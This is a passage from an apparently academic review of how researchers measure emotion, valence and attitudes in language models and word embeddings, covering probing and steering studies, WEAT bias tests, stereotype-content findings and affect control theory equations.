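A probe that can tell "I am absolutely furious about this" from a neutral sentence may have found how the model represents anger, or only how it represents the word "furious". This problem affects both emotional labels and emotional passages. Keeman (2026) points out in *AIPsy-Affect* that most texts used in this research name the emotions they are meant to express, so we can't tell from the results which of the two a probe has found.

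Keeman uses 480 short texts that contain no emotion words. In the main set of 384, half describe situations that would provoke one of eight emotions, and each has a neutral partner with the same characters, setting and approximate length. In one text meant to convey rage, a man finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. He picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. In the neutral partner, the fund has grown by 4 percent, and he picks up the phone to check the balance. Another 48 texts describe emotional situations with lower stakes. The last 48 describe vivid but unemotional scenes, such as a lathe cutting brass, to test whether a probe merely responds to detailed writing.

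Keeman ran an existing emotion classifier on the texts to check that the emotion words were gone. It identified the intended emotion in 5.2 percent of them, compared with 82.5 percent of ordinary texts that contain emotion words. It still rated the emotional texts as more emotional than the neutral texts paired with them.

*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) tested six Llama and Gemma models on an earlier, smaller version of this new collection, with 96 emotional texts and their neutral partners. In all six models, probes separated the emotional texts from the neutral ones perfectly and did not misclassify vivid unemotional scenes as emotional. Identifying which of the eight emotions a text conveyed was harder without emotion words. On a measure where 1 is perfect, performance fell by 5 to 7 percent in the models with a billion parameters, but by less than 2 percent in those with eight or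 nine billion.

These results rule out the idea that probes detect only the names of emotions, but other words could still help the probes. The emotional texts in the larger collection include more words such as "death", "died" and "wrong", and a simple word-counting program that scores sentiment also separated them from their neutral partners. Keeman shows that this program can't identify the emotions, since it rates the rage texts as slightly positive and the amazement texts as negative. But "death" is an unpleasant word in any lexicon, so a valence probe could still succeed partly because of single words. The probes in the earlier study reached their perfect scores in early layers, and Sofroniew and colleagues found that early layers in Claude mostly reflect the connotations of nearby words, while later layers reflect more of the context.

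Changing a number is a stricter test because it leaves the vocabulary almost identical. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a message from someone who feels great after taking a painkiller and wants more. When they raised the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers. The digits 1 and 8 don't have connotations of terror, so the difference must come from what the dose means. *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, which studies the components that produce emotional text, controls for wording differently. It gives the model texts without emotion words and guides it to respond with different emotions, so differences in the hidden states can't come from those texts.

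### From the mood of a text to an attitude toward something

Even a perfect valence probe would not necessarily measure an attitude. A eulogy for a nurse is sad but expresses warmth toward the nurse. An advertisement can express cheer about one product and contempt for another. A group can also get a low score merely because it appears in sad stories, as with sympathy in word embeddings.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors in Claude mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current or next few words. They looked for a probe that would track a character's emotion throughout a conversation but did not find one. The model used one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and a nearly orthogonal set for the other speaker's, and both sets worked equally for the user, the assistant and invented characters. An "angry" reading on a user's message is therefore no evidence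 that the model has a negative attitude toward the user.

A researcher can get closer to attitudes by comparing a model's hidden states for an object with a choice it makes about that object. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude every possible pair from a list of 64 activities and asked it to choose between them. They used the choices to calculate Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then measured each emotion vector's activation while the model read about each activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

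Adding the "blissful" vector at the words for half of the activities raised those activities' preference scores by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been level with another would be preferred 77 percent of the time after the first change and 15 percent after the second. Across 35 emotion vectors, those that correlated more strongly with preferences also changed them more when added, with a correlation of 0.85. Claude was only answering a question about its preferences and did not have to carry out the activities.

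In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) started from choices instead of emotions. They showed Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time, such as a mathematics problem and a story, and had each model pick one to complete. They used many such choices to calculate a utility for each task, then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the hidden state at the end of the task description. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On topics left out of training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

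A probe could do this by recognising the kind of task, without any representation of how much the model favours it. Gilg and colleagues distinguish descriptive properties, such as an ice cream being cold, from evaluative ones, such as it being good. To separate the two, they kept the tasks the same and changed the model's preferences by instructing it to play an evil character. For comparison, they trained a second probe on a separate model that only encodes what a text contains. The table shows the average score for harmful tasks minus that for harmless tasks on the same topics.

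| | Ordinary assistant | Evil character |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's hidden states | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Only the scores from Gemma's hidden states changed sign. This supports the evaluative interpretation, though the text encoder's scores did change sign in another test, when the instructions told the model to lie. A smaller intervention gave a similar result. When the instructions said that the model adores or hates a subject such as cheese, changes in the probe's scores for tasks about that subject correlated with changes in the model's choices at about 0.95.

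Gilg and colleagues then steered Gemma by adding the probe's direction to the words of one task and subtracting it from those of the other. Reversing the sign moved the probability of choosing the first task from about 0.01 to about 0.99. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The probe's direction, trained on the ordinary assistant, controlled choices almost as well when the model played other characters. In Qwen, the same method produced no such swing, even though the probe had predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's.

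The direction may also encode more than preference. It separated true statements from false ones in both models, which Gilg and colleagues regard as a sign that it generalises. But the probe could equally have picked up something broader, such as whether an ordinary assistant would approve of a text. They also found several orthogonal directions that all predicted the choices, so they don't claim to have found the only one.

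### Valence attached to a meaningless place

Models may already have attitudes toward tasks and activities such as fraud and mathematics, because they have read about them many times and their developers have trained them on how to respond. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, avoided this problem by giving models an attitude toward something they had no reason to like or dislike. Their experiment resembles a standard animal experiment in which a rat receives a drug in one of two chambers and later prefers or avoids that chamber.

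Berg and Kaiser derived the valence direction from short passages that describe states such as contentment and dread without naming them. They subtracted the average hidden state for negative passages from the average for positive ones, then removed the main directions in which neutral passages vary. In each session, the model "visited" two zones with arbitrary names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and wrote a few sentences about each visit. The researchers steered the model toward positive or negative valence during visits to one zone. They then switched steering off and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in.

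Models tended to choose the zone with positive steering and avoid the one with negative steering. An obvious explanation is that steering changes what the model writes, so a model that has described a zone as oppressive and full of dread has that description in its context when it chooses. Berg and Kaiser call this the text channel.

A second channel exists because of how models process text. For every token, a model stores numbers computed from its hidden states, known as the key-value cache, and uses them when it processes later tokens. The numbers stored during a steered visit remain in the cache after steering stops. They can influence the choice even if the words are the same, which Berg and Kaiser call the hidden-state channel. To separate the channels, they combined steered and unsteered text with steered and unsteered caches:

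| Condition | Model wrote the descriptions | Model computed the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Original session | with steering | with steering |
| Text only | with steering | without steering |
| Fixed text | without steering | with steering |
| Fixed text, baseline | without steering | without steering |

They measured the preference as

*m* = log *p*(steered zone) − log *p*(other zone)

where each *p* is the probability the model gives to the zone's name. The text channel is the effect of steering on *m* in the "text only" condition. The hidden-state channel is the difference between the original session and "text only", or, more cleanly, between the two fixed-text conditions. With fixed text, the model reads exactly the same words in both conditions, and none of them came from a steered model.

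In one fixed-text session with OLMo-2-32B, *m* was 1.78 without steering and 3.53 with full positive steering. These values correspond to odds (e^*m*) of about 6 to 1 and 34 to 1 in favour of the steered zone. The model would have chosen that zone anyway, so the hidden state strengthened a preference without changing the decision. Over 160 sessions, *m* rose steadily with the amount of steering. The two ways of measuring the hidden-state channel gave similar results. They differed detectably in three models, by 11 to 16 percent of the effect.

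The effect was robust in five of the seven models Berg and Kaiser tested, all except Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. It reversed when they asked the model which zone it would rather avoid, so steering does not simply make the model more likely to name a given zone. The effect also appeared when the model wrote nothing about its visits.

To check that valence was responsible, Berg and Kaiser repeated the experiment with directions for indoor–outdoor, large–small and fast–slow, all nearly orthogonal to valence. In the five models with a clear effect, these changed the choices less than valence did. Osgood's short form also uses the last two contrasts, with big–small measuring potency and fast–slow measuring activity. The comparison suggests that evaluation matters more for this kind of choice than potency or activity, although physical size is only a small part of potency.

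### Preference training and other people's choices

OLMo's developers have published versions of the model from several stages of training, so Berg and Kaiser could see when the effect appears. It was nearly absent after the initial training on text. It grew somewhat when the model learned to imitate good answers, and reached about its final size during direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. The valence direction hardly changed over these stages, and cosines between versions were above 0.99. Preference training apparently taught the model to use an existing representation of valence when choosing. The evidence comes from one family of models, so other training methods may have different effects.

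Berg and Kaiser also asked whose attitude they had changed. They rewrote the descriptions so that a woman called Maya visited the zones, and steered the model during her visits. In the three models they tested, this changed the model's own choice 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 times as much as steering during its own visits did. Other wordings of the question gave ratios between 0.64 and 1.22, and steering during the model's own visits did not consistently have a larger effect. In another version, they asked which zone Sam, who had never been to either, would choose. Steering affected these predictions at least as much as it affected the model's own choice.

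The models seem to treat the steered valence as a property of the zone, something like "K7 is a nice place", that anyone choosing a zone would take into account. This makes it fairly literally an attitude toward an object. As with prompted ratings, however, a model's own view is hard to tell apart from its view of what people in general would say, and in the zones experiment the two changed together.

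In a last experiment, OLMo had one tool to apply steering to itself and another to remove it. The researchers did not tell the model what the steering did. It removed strong negative steering on about 35 percent of turns and weaker negative steering on 21 percent, compared with 7 percent for random directions and 4 to 5 percent for positive steering. It did not apply positive steering significantly more often than in conversations where it had not been steered. Since the model could read its own gloomy sentences, it may have removed negative steering in response to the text alone. Berg and Kaiser take no position on whether any experience accompanies these effects.

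### What steering shows about cause

If adding a direction to a model's hidden states changes its choice and adding a random direction of the same size doesn't, something specific to the first direction caused the change. But that direction might still play little part in the model's ordinary choices.

At full strength, the vector Berg and Kaiser added was 30 percent as long as a typical hidden state in OLMo and 70 percent as long in Mistral Small, which may push hidden states far outside the range that ordinary text produces. To address this, they reduced the strength in steps to one thirty-second in three models, or about 1 percent of the length of a typical hidden state in OLMo, and could still detect the effect.

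The fixed-text design has another limitation. Without steering, the text determines the hidden states, so the valence in the cache cannot change while the text stays the same. The experiment shows that the choice is sensitive to valence in the cache, but it does not show whether cheerful or gloomy words in an ordinary conversation affect the choice through that valence or through some other property of the text.

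Removing a direction, instead of adding it, can test whether a model relies on it. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, did this in two small Qwen models that had to classify tweets as positive or negative. A probe that used only eight emotion directions classified 89 percent of tweets correctly in the smaller model and 91 percent in the larger, so these directions contained plenty of relevant information. The researchers then removed them from the hidden states and, for comparison, separately removed random directions while keeping the size of the change equal. Removing the emotion directions reduced accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random ones. On film reviews, the extra loss was below 0.7 points and not statistically significant.

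The models may rely little on these directions, or they may hold the same information in several places and use another copy when one is missing. Gilg and colleagues found that several independent directions predict the same choices, which makes the second explanation plausible. The best evidence that a model ordinarily uses such directions comes from Claude, where the emotion vectors that tracked preferences without steering also changed them most when added. This match held across 35 emotions, which would be unlikely if the vectors affected preferences only under artificial conditions.

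## Attitudes toward people and social groups

Researchers measured attitudes toward social groups in word embeddings years before they studied models' preferences between tasks. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan turned the IAT into a calculation on word vectors, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017).

### The Word Embedding Association Test

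The test needs two sets of target words, such as flowers (*X*) and insects (*Y*), and two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant words (*A*) and unpleasant ones (*B*). The association of a single target word *w* is

*s*(*w*) = mean cos(*w*, *a*) − mean cos(*w*, *b*)

where *a* runs over the pleasant words and *b* over the unpleasant ones. The effect size compares the two sets of targets:

*d* = (mean of *s* over *X* − mean of *s* over *Y*) / standard deviation of *s* over all targets

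Here is a calculation with invented cosines:

| Word | Mean cosine with pleasant words | Mean cosine with unpleasant words | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| tulip | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| wasp | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| flea | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.20 |

The flowers average 0.15 and the insects −0.15. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.158, so *d* = 0.30 / 0.158 = 1.90, close to the maximum of 2. To test for significance, the researcher repeatedly splits the target words at random into two equal sets and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the one between flowers and insects. Four words can be split in only six ways, and only the real split gives a difference of 0.30, so *p* is 1/6. With 25 flowers and 25 insects, as in the actual test, there are more than 100 trillion splits.

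*s*(*w*) is proportional to the cosine between the word's vector and an axis running from unpleasant to pleasant words. The test therefore shares the weaknesses of other axis-based measures, such as sensitivity to word frequency.

Caliskan and colleagues applied it to GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. They chose IATs that concerned general attitudes and had published word lists, and the vectors reproduced the direction of all eight:

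| Association | *d* in people (IAT) | *d* in vectors (WEAT) |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics with male words, arts with female words | 0.82 | 1.06 |
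| Science with male words, arts with female words | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental illness temporary, physical illness permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young people's names pleasant, old people's names unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The two columns are not on the same scale, because the variation in the IAT comes from people's response times and the variation in the WEAT comes from differences between words. An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), likens the WEAT to knowing the average association of everyone who wrote the text without knowing how the writers differed. So the 1.81 for careers and families is not evidence that the web is more sexist than the people who took the IAT.

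The labels in the table also suggest more than the test can establish. Adding 0.25 to all four invented scores would make every word, including wasps and fleas, closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, but *d* would still be 1.90. *ML-EAT* (2024) points out that this happened with age, where both the young and the old names were closer to the pleasant words and the young names were closer still. Dividing all the scores by ten would not change *d* either, so a large value of *d* means that two groups are consistently separated, not that they are far apart.

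Some associations also reflect facts about the world. Using a related test, Caliskan and colleagues measured how strongly the vectors for 50 occupations were associated with female words. The strength of this association correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States. The link between "nurse" and women may therefore reflect who works as a nurse, but no employment statistic could justify a link between African American names and unpleasant words.

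### Whether readers notice the same associations

An embedding score measures associations in a body of text, but readers might not notice them. Müller, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2025) tested this with sentences about Italians in *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?*. In an earlier study of 697,913 German news articles, word vectors had placed Italians about midway between fear and admiration.

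An implicit association of this kind needs two sentences. One might mention an Italian actor, and another, in a different article, might call an actor's performance admirable. The word "actor" then links Italians to admiration, although neither sentence calls Italians admirable. The researchers collected 347 such pairs for admiration, 347 for fear, with linking words such as "escalation", and 347 for neither emotion. They found too few sentences linking Italians to fear, so they used sentences about Spaniards and changed the nationality.

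They then deleted every other mention of Italians from the news articles, inserted one set of sentences, and trained new embeddings, repeating this 100 times for each set. The fear sentences typically moved the word for "Italian" toward fear, and the admiration sentences typically moved it toward admiration. With the neutral sentences, it typically fell in between.

Next, 1,937 German speakers each read 25 pairs from one set and rated how the sentences portrayed Italians. The set they read accounted for 20 percent of the variance in ratings of how positive the portrayal was, 21 percent for admiration and 16 percent for fear. Readers agreed with the embeddings on every comparison, except that the admiration sentences did not make Italians seem less frightening than the neutral sentences did. Fear and admiration are therefore not exact opposites, though the score places them at two ends of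 one scale.

The experiment probably overstates what people absorb from the news, because participants read both halves of each pair within minutes of each other. The fear sets also included frightening sentences that did not mention Italians, and these could have affected the ratings. Müller and colleagues chose a group with a balanced reputation and caution that the method may fail for groups that readers already have firm views about.

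### Word associations in people and three models

A chatbot's associations may differ from those in the text it learned from. In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) compared the free associations of people with those of Mistral, Llama 3 and Haiku, a small Claude model. In a free association task, the respondent sees a cue word and gives the first three words that come to mind. The data cover about 12,000 cues, with 100 repetitions per cue for people and for each model.

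Abramski and colleagues built a network that links each cue to its responses, with stronger links for more frequent responses. To measure how closely two words are associated, they placed "activation" on one word and let it spread. At each step, half of a word's activation stays and the rest moves to its neighbours in proportion to link strength. If "nurse" starts with 100 units and has links of strength 30 to "hospital" and 20 to "kind", then after one step "nurse" has 50 units, "hospital" 30 and "kind" 20. In earlier research, activation in such networks correlated with how quickly people recognise a word after seeing a related one, so the method has some connection to the response times that the IAT measures.

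For gender, researchers activated pairs such as "woman" and "man" and compared how much activation reached 25 stereotypically female adjectives, such as "gentle", and 25 stereotypically male ones, such as "forceful". For religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation, they tested whether activation from a group's name went more to words that people rate as pleasant.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
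| Gender | Strongest stereotypes overall | Same stereotypes in all three, weakest in Mistral |
| Religion | Buddhist and Christian more positive, Muslim and atheist more negative | Muslim more positive than in people, and above Christian in Mistral and Llama 3 |
| Ethnicity | European most positive, African most negative | African still more negative, but European not the most positive |
| Sexual orientation | Almost no difference | Differences in all three; Llama 3 more positive about gay and lesbian, more negative about bisexual |

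The models differentiated more strongly between religions than people did. For ethnicity, people's differences were at least as large as the models'.

A last test measured how strongly "Democrat" and "Republican" activated words for eight emotions. People associated Republicans more with anger, disgust, fear and sadness, while Llama 3 associated these emotions more with Democrats. All three models associated trust more with Republicans, the opposite of the human result. But these findings depend on how activation is scaled. With another common scaling, all eight emotions in a given network, including both joy and sadness, were associated more with the same party. Abramski and colleagues chose the scaling whose results better fitted a theory of emotion, which is a weak basis for conclusions about a model's politics.

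The other results have problems too. The network has a single entry for each spelling, so "straight" covers lines as well as people, and "African" covers wildlife and wars as well as people. Haiku's network is also sparse, averaging 8 links per word, compared with 26 for people and 28 for Llama 3. Some differences between Haiku and people may reflect how varied its answers were rather than what it associates with a group.

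### One association, measured directly and indirectly

In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Hedwig Oldenhof and colleagues mainly asked whether people and models associate Straattaal with people from a migration background, and they measured this association both directly and indirectly. Straattaal, or "street language", mixes Dutch with words from Sranan, Moroccan languages and others; *doekoe*, for example, means money.

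In an Implicit Association Test, 83 Dutch speakers sorted Straattaal and standard Dutch words along with names such as Mohamed and Thomas. Their average score was 0.99 on a scale from −2 to 2, which indicates a strong association between the type of word and the type of name. They also rated both varieties directly on 100-point scales.

Seven models did the same rating task, along with an indirect one that Bai and colleagues had devised for language models. In the indirect task, the model is given two names and a list of words, and assigns each word to one of the names. A score of 1 means it always assigns Straattaal words to the name associated with a migration background and standard words to the other, and −1 means the reverse. The models' list had 75 Straattaal words and their standard equivalents. A separate group of 40 people did a shorter version with six of each. The table's rating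 columns show how much more strongly respondents associated Straattaal with a migration background than they did Standard Dutch, and how much less favourably they rated it, both in points.

| | Word assignment | Migration background | Less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 45 | 44 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.87 | 50 | 6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 50 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 34 | 11 |
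| GPT-5-mini | 0.55 | 44 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.48 | −2 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 | 41 | 29 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.05 | −18 | −10 |

Most models associate Straattaal with migration about as strongly as people do, but they rate it much less negatively. Part of this gap arises because the models' figures average over prompts that told them to answer as a Straattaal speaker, as a non-speaker, or with no role. The reported differences between these conditions imply that, without a role, the models rated Straattaal about 25 points below Standard Dutch on average, which is closer to the human figure but still much smaller.

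The roles assigned to the models affected ratings far more than real group membership did. Human speakers and non-speakers of Straattaal differed by 21 points in how favourably they rated it, while the models' ratings differed by 68 points between roles. In the role of a speaker, the models preferred Straattaal to Standard Dutch. A researcher who used such prompts to simulate a group's attitudes would greatly exaggerate the disagreement between groups.

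The association with migration is also partly accurate, since Straattaal arose in neighbourhoods with many migrants. To score high, a model must have learned this or at least recognise the words. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1 score highest, which may be because they have learned the variety better. Qwen's near-zero score could reflect a poor grasp of Straattaal more than fairness. When Oldenhof and colleagues kept only the words that each model could paraphrase correctly, the scores fell slightly, by 0.08.

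They also doubt that the word-assignment task measures anything implicit in the psychological sense. When people did it, 100 of the 160 completed lists followed the stereotype without exception, as if the participants had spotted the two categories and applied a rule. Naming the categories in the instructions did not change people's scores but raised the models' scores by 0.36. The task is indirect, but it does not require a quick response, and respondents can work out its purpose.

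Among people, IAT scores and direct ratings of the migration association correlated at 0.19. Across models and roles, word assignment and direct ratings correlated at 0.58 when the prompt did not name the categories. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that people have partly separate automatic and deliberate processes, while both tasks draw on the same learned associations in a model. The gap may also arise because nearly all the people had a strong association, which leaves little variation to correlate, while the models, which included GPT-5.1 and Qwen, varied more. Differences in how well the models handle Dutch slang could produce much of the 0.58 correlation.

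### Which biases persist in language models

Few groups appear in studies of both word embeddings and language models, and the studies use different words and scales. Race and gender allow a rough comparison. Anti-Black bias has evidently persisted from embeddings to chatbots. African American names were less pleasant than European American ones in the GloVe vectors, and "African" had more negative associations than other ethnicities in all three of Abramski and colleagues' models. Oldenhof and colleagues cite an experiment by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in which models chose more negative adjectives for speakers of African American English than for speakers of Standard American English who said the same thing.

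Gender stereotypes have also persisted from embeddings to language models. The embeddings linked women to family and the arts and men to careers and science, and the three models linked women to gentleness and men to force. The models' stereotypes were weaker than people's in the same task, but one can't say whether they were weaker than those in the embeddings.

The clearest reversal concerns Muslims, whom Mistral and Llama 3 associated with more pleasant words than they did Christians, while people did the opposite. The original WEAT did not cover religion, so this comparison is between models and people. For age, there are results for embeddings but none for these three models.

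Abramski and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected some attitudes while trying to remove bias. This could explain the results for Muslims and for gay and lesbian people, but developers have at least as much reason to correct bias against Africans, and that bias persists. The free associations also came only from finished models, so they can't show what changed during training.

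In *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Mixtral and Llama 3 for 50 characteristics that most Americans would associate with each of 87 social categories, such as nurses, immigrants and rich people. On a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), the characteristics averaged 0.19 for ChatGPT and 0.26 for Mixtral, both chatbots, and −0.03 for Llama 3, which they used in a version without chatbot training. Such training may make models speak more kindly of groups in general, though the three models also differ in many other ways. Weeber and colleagues' comparisons of the same models before and after tuning gave more mixed results.

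Gaps between groups can remain even when a language model describes people more kindly overall. ChatGPT still described poor people more negatively than rich people on most of the dimensions that Nicolas and Caliskan measured.

### What potency and activity add

A test that uses only pleasant and unpleasant words can't distinguish a group that people like and look down on from one that they like and look up to. Suppose that evaluation and potency are the exact diagonals of warmth and competence, as in Kervyn and colleagues' picture:

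evaluation = (competence + warmth) / √2

potency = (competence − warmth) / √2

A group that scores 2 on warmth and 0 on competence gets 1.41 on evaluation and −1.41 on potency, so it is good but weak. A group that scores 0 on warmth and 2 on competence also gets 1.41 on evaluation, but its potency is 1.41. A group that scores −2 on warmth and 0 on competence is bad but strong. The WEAT with pleasant and unpleasant words would score the first two groups equally.

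People's treatment of a group varies with their stereotype of it. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) uses warmth and competence because, in the stereotype content model, people feel contempt for groups low on both and are more likely to harass or neglect them. A test of evaluation alone can't distinguish a group that people pity from one that they envy. It still has some merit, since *Artificial Impressions* (2025) notes that people tend to give warmth more weight than competence when they judge others face to face.

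Warmth and competence appear in embeddings as well as in chatbots' answers. According to *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model* (2022), researchers who used lists of relevant words to measure the two dimensions in word embeddings recovered stereotypes that psychologists had already documented. In Nicolas and Caliskan's data, warmth consists of sociability and morality, and competence consists of ability and assertiveness. The table shows where the average characteristic fell on each of these four parts, from −1 (low) to 1 (high), with figures from an earlier study of people for comparison.

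| | People | Llama 3, without chatbot training | ChatGPT | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociability | −0.02 | −0.14 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Morality | −0.09 | −0.14 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Ability | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Assertiveness | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The two chatbots described groups as friendlier, more moral and more able than either people or Llama 3 without chatbot training did. Assertiveness, which includes words such as "toughness" and is the closest of the four dimensions to potency, hardly differed among them. If chatbot training caused these differences, it changed how good groups appear far more than how forceful they appear. A test that measured only evaluation would detect the improvement but would not show that assertiveness stayed nearly the same.

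Warmth and competence covered about 54 percent of the characteristics that ChatGPT and Mixtral listed and 63 percent of Llama 3's. Adding dimensions such as status, health, beliefs and appearance raised coverage to between 88 and 94 percent. These percentages measure what share of answers concerned a given topic, not how much of the variance between groups the dimensions explain.

Nicolas and Caliskan also asked each model how positively it rated the groups, and report how much of the variance in those ratings they could explain. For ChatGPT, the pleasantness of the listed characteristics explained 24 percent, and adding the full set of dimensions raised this to 53 percent. The same addition raised the figure from 28 to 43 percent for Mixtral and from 29 to 34 percent for Llama 3, whose ratings had to come from the chatbot version. Extra predictors nearly always raise explained variance somewhat,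 but ChatGPT's more than doubled. A model's overall evaluation of a group thus depends on what the stereotype is about as well as on how pleasant its words are.

Open-ended answers also show which traits respondents bring up on their own, which rating scales can't show because respondents have to answer every scale. Americans rate nurses and doctors about equally on warmth and competence, but when describing them freely, they mostly mention warmth for nurses and competence for doctors. ChatGPT similarly brought up sociability more often for women and assertiveness more often for men.

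Activity has received the least attention. None of these studies measures the same groups on evaluation, potency and activity, and research on groups in language models seldom reports all three. This omission is serious for age, because age defined the groups at both extremes of activity in Kervyn and colleagues' survey. The WEAT compared young and old names only on pleasantness, where both were positive. The same formula works with "fast", "lively", "slow" and "quiet" as attribute words, and might well show a bigger difference.

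Gender stereotypes also seem to depend heavily on potency and activity. The male adjectives in Abramski and colleagues' list include "dominant", "forceful" and "active", and the female ones include "submissive", "gentle" and "quiet". Many of the female adjectives are pleasant, while "greedy", "hostile" and "reckless" are on the male list. A test of evaluation alone might therefore show that a model favours women, even if the model consistently describes them as weaker than men.

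## How models judge people from what they do

People judge others by what they do as well as by the group they belong to. A nurse who shouts at a patient makes a worse impression than one who helps. Affect control theory, a sociological theory that motivated researchers to compile EPA dictionaries, predicts such impressions with equations. Researchers have used these predictions to test whether language models combine associations as people do.

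### From ratings to impressions

The theory describes an event as an actor, a behaviour and an object (the person acted on). Each has a stable EPA rating that members of a culture largely share. The event creates temporary impressions, which can differ from the stable ratings. *How emoji and word embedding helps to unveil emotional transitions* (Mostafavi and Porter, 2021) introduces the theory with the example of a nurse who shouts at a patient. The nurse seems more active and less good than other nurses, and the patient seems less powerful.

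Nine equations predict the impressions, one for each dimension of the actor, the behaviour and the object. Researchers estimated them from people's ratings of events. This is the equation for the actor's evaluation:

*A*′ₑ = −0.26 + 0.41*A*ₑ + 0.42*B*ₑ − 0.02*B*ₚ − 0.10*B*ₐ + 0.03*O*ₑ + 0.06*O*ₚ + 0.05*A*ₑ*B*ₑ + 0.03*A*ₑ*O*ₚ + 0.12*B*ₑ*O*ₑ − 0.05*B*ₑ*O*ₚ − 0.05*B*ₚ*O*ₑ + 0.03*A*ₑ*B*ₑ*O*ₑ − 0.02*A*ₑ*B*ₑ*O*ₚ

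*A*, *B* and *O* stand for the actor, behaviour and object, and the subscripts e, p and a for evaluation, potency and activity. (Mostafavi and Porter label this the equation for activity, which must be a slip. It has no term for the actor's own activity, and its result for the nurse is negative, although they expect a shouting nurse to seem more active.)

"Shout at" has the ratings [−1.08, 0.85, 1.89], and Mostafavi and Porter calculate an impression of −0.65 for the nurse. One gets the same result by assuming that nurses have an evaluation of 1.65 and that patients have an evaluation of 0.9 and a potency of −0.7:

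| Part of the equation | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Constant | −0.26 |
| The nurse's evaluation | 0.68 |
| The evaluation of shouting | −0.45 |
| The potency and activity of shouting | −0.21 |
| The patient's evaluation and potency | −0.02 |
| Products of two or three ratings | −0.39 |
| Impression of the nurse | −0.65 |

The nurse goes from fairly good to slightly bad. Being a nurse still counts in the actor's favour, but the shouting outweighs it.

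### Why the recipient matters

The patient's ratings affect the impression of the actor almost entirely through the products, especially 0.12*B*ₑ*O*ₑ, which multiplies the goodness of the act by the goodness of the person who receives it. This product is positive when both are good or both are bad, so being kind to good people or harsh to bad ones improves the impression of the actor.

Suppose that the nurse deals with a scrooge instead, whom Jung and Hoey's lexicon puts at −2.2 on evaluation and −0.2 on potency. For a kind act, "help" has the ratings [3.43, 2.56, 1.62] in Shank, Hammond and Sajjad (2025), in *Predicting Affective Impressions in Human-Computer Interaction*. The equation gives these evaluations of the nurse, who starts at 1.65 in every case:

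| | Patient | Scrooge |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse helps | 2.48 | 0.90 |
| Nurse shouts at | −0.65 | 0.06 |

How much an act changes the impression of a nurse depends on who receives it. Helping a patient makes the nurse seem better than nurses in general, while helping a scrooge makes the nurse seem worse. Shouting at either one makes the nurse seem worse, but much less so when the target is a scrooge. Each extra point of goodness in the act adds 0.71 points to the impression of the nurse when the target is a patient, but only 0.15 when it is a scrooge.

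### Deflection and the next act

Deflection is the distance between the impressions and the stable ratings:

deflection = √Σ(impression − stable rating)²

where the sum runs over all nine numbers. (Some researchers leave out the square root, which doesn't change which of two events has the larger deflection.) When the nurse shouts at the patient, the nurse's evaluation alone contributes (−0.65 − 1.65)² = 5.29 to the sum, so the deflection is at least 2.3, whatever the other eight numbers are. Helping the patient contributes only (2.48 − 1.65)² = 0.69 for the same term. It isn't zero, because the nurse now seems better than a nurse is supposed to be.

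According to the theory, people find high deflection distressing and act to keep it low. *Learning affective meanings that derives the social behavior* (2022) describes how to predict what someone will do after an event disturbs the usual meanings. One solves the equations for the EPA profile of the act that would best restore those meanings, then searches the dictionary for behaviours with a similar profile.

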